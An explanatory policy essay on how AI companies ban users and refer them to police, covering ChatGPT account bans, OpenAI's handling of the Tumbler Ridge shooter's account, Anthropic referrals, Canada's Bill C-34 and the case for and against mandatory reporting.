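In November 2026, ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month for the Pro plan, complained of sudden bans. The Russian technology site iXBT collected their complaints in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения*. One Pro subscriber had received no warning and suspected the ban was due to connecting through VPN servers in different countries. Another user said OpenAI had banned their account over a supposed link to one it had closed earlier, and had rejected the appeal in about an hour. A third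 said OpenAI had rejected one appeal within minutes and another in about a minute.

People who lose an account can also lose their conversations and notes. Claude users had made similar complaints about bans and VPNs in October. OpenAI had not explained the new complaints or said how many people they affected, so nobody outside the company could tell how many bans were mistakes. None of the reported cases involved weapons requests, but a toxicologist banned over biology questions would face the same problem if the company gave no reason, because they couldn't explain an innocent question without knowing which one caused the ban.

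If a provider decides an appeal in a minute, a person probably did not read months of conversations first. Automated rejection may be reasonable for a reseller with thousands of fake accounts, but not for someone who has used the same account for four years and may have set off a false alarm. A provider could give a general reason, such as "suspected link to a banned account", without revealing how it found the link.

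### Tumbler Ridge

The German broadcaster DW reported that on 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead two members of her family and then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The killings changed OpenAI's approach to police referrals, although they were unrelated to CBRN weapons.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. She had written about gun violence scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did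 not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until after the attack.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had discovered a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company found this account only after her name became public.

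O'Leary defended the original decision by saying that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had wanted to report the account at the time, so the case for reporting it did not depend entirely on hindsight. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the fatal attack the following February.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told Canada it had already loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

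If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, rechecking recent bans might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar before the attack. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer each one to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

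OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

These changes did not settle how OpenAI should treat weapons requests. In the cases the Wall Street Journal reported in July, the company had suspended users without telling the police. The user who asked about ricin and spoke of killing their parents had named a method and victims, so even strict criteria should have led at least to an urgent review. But the cases went back to the summer of 2025, and it is unclear whether OpenAI handled this one before or after it changed its criteria.

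### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said in its 30 October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total doesn't show whether referrals had increased since Tumbler Ridge, or how many involved CBRN weapons.

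OpenAI sends about 700 reports a day to the clearing house for child abuse material. Reviewers can often identify that material by looking at it, but referring someone for planned violence requires them to guess what that person will do next.

Anthropic has also referred users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, by the business consultant Brinsa (2026), describes two cases. In August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him. The second case is that of the Florida woman who faces a felony charge over a threat to shoot up a sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

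Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing its threshold or explaining who makes the decision and how quickly, though he does not think it should have ignored either user. The San Francisco user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, more than three days later. That is a long time if the company thought an attack was imminent, and if it didn't, it was using a test other than imminence.

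### What the law requires

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of November. The bill would require AI chatbot services to be open about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). It would also require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

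As the government describes it, the bill would require companies to disclose their thresholds but would not set one for them, so a company could apparently keep a high threshold as long as it published it. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, the bill also would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. Administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences.

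It is unclear which AI services the bill would cover. *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, finds that ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the bill's definition. The uncertain part is whether someone could use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Osler thinks the wording is broad and expects it to cover general-purpose assistants.

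A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 19 November. After any amendments, the bill would have to pass the remaining stages in both the House and the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The committee was still hearing witnesses on 1 December, according to Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes a more direct duty. Article 18 requires hosting services to notify the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot depends partly on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service, a category written mainly for websites and social media.

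In the United States, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The Stored Communications Act allows communications providers to disclose users' messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Neither law requires a company to report a user just for asking how to make a weapon.

### The case for and against mandatory reporting

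Supporters of a reporting duty can point to how OpenAI handled Tumbler Ridge. A few people at a private company made the decision, and the public learned about it only after eight people had died. The police can also check information that a provider doesn't have, such as earlier complaints or access to firearms. Solomon said Canadians expect companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

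Companies already face legal pressure to report more. Besides British Columbia's lawsuit, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helped users plan violence, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A company worried about liability may report too many people. A law could limit this over-reporting by clearly defining when companies don't have to report someone.

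The main danger of a low referral threshold is that police will investigate many people who were never going to hurt anyone. As an invented example, suppose a provider flags 100,000 users for violent content in a year, and 10 of them will carry out an attack. The table compares two referral thresholds.

| Invented example | Future attackers referred | Other users referred |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 |
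| Lower threshold | 10 of 10 | About 5,000 |

The lower threshold catches one more attacker, but it also sends the police reports on about 4,000 more people who would not have attacked anyone. A careful visit might help some of them. For others, a report could lead to a search, an arrest or a dangerous confrontation over a joke, a story or a private expression of anger.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lower reporting thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that they would encourage companies to watch users more closely. He also warns that similar reporting duties could spread to email, text messages and files stored online, and eventually cover almost everything people write. Solomon's request that OpenAI recheck a year of flagged messages shows how a government can extend monitoring to old conversations without new legislation.

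Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. A legal duty to report users could make the concern about searches more serious, because companies would then be passing private conversations to the police on the state's orders.

Scientists would have particular reason to worry, because filters already mistake some of their work for weapons development and block the answers. If each mistake could also lead to a police report, some scientists would stop using AI for legitimate work on viruses and toxins. Those with insecure jobs or visas might be the most cautious, because even a short investigation could put their job or visa at risk.

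Anthropic's five biological cases also show that ordinary police referrals are poorly suited to some weapons research. Several of the researchers worked on state-supported projects, so their own police would have little reason to investigate them. Anthropic shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities and other AI companies, which makes more sense for a possible state programme than calling the local police.

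A narrow duty would be easier to defend. It could apply when a user says they intend to hurt someone and seeks practical means of doing it. The ricin user would probably meet that test, but a virologist with an unusual question would not, nor would most people who write violent fiction. The test would miss a careful attacker who never mentions a motive, so it could not replace monitoring.

Outsiders could also review difficult cases. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations. This would reduce a company's power to decide alone, but more people could read private conversations before anyone had established that the user was dangerous.

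Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to the police each year. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and some data. The report could help settle the argument over thresholds only if it included how many referrals led the police to a real threat and how many led them to someone who had done nothing wrong.
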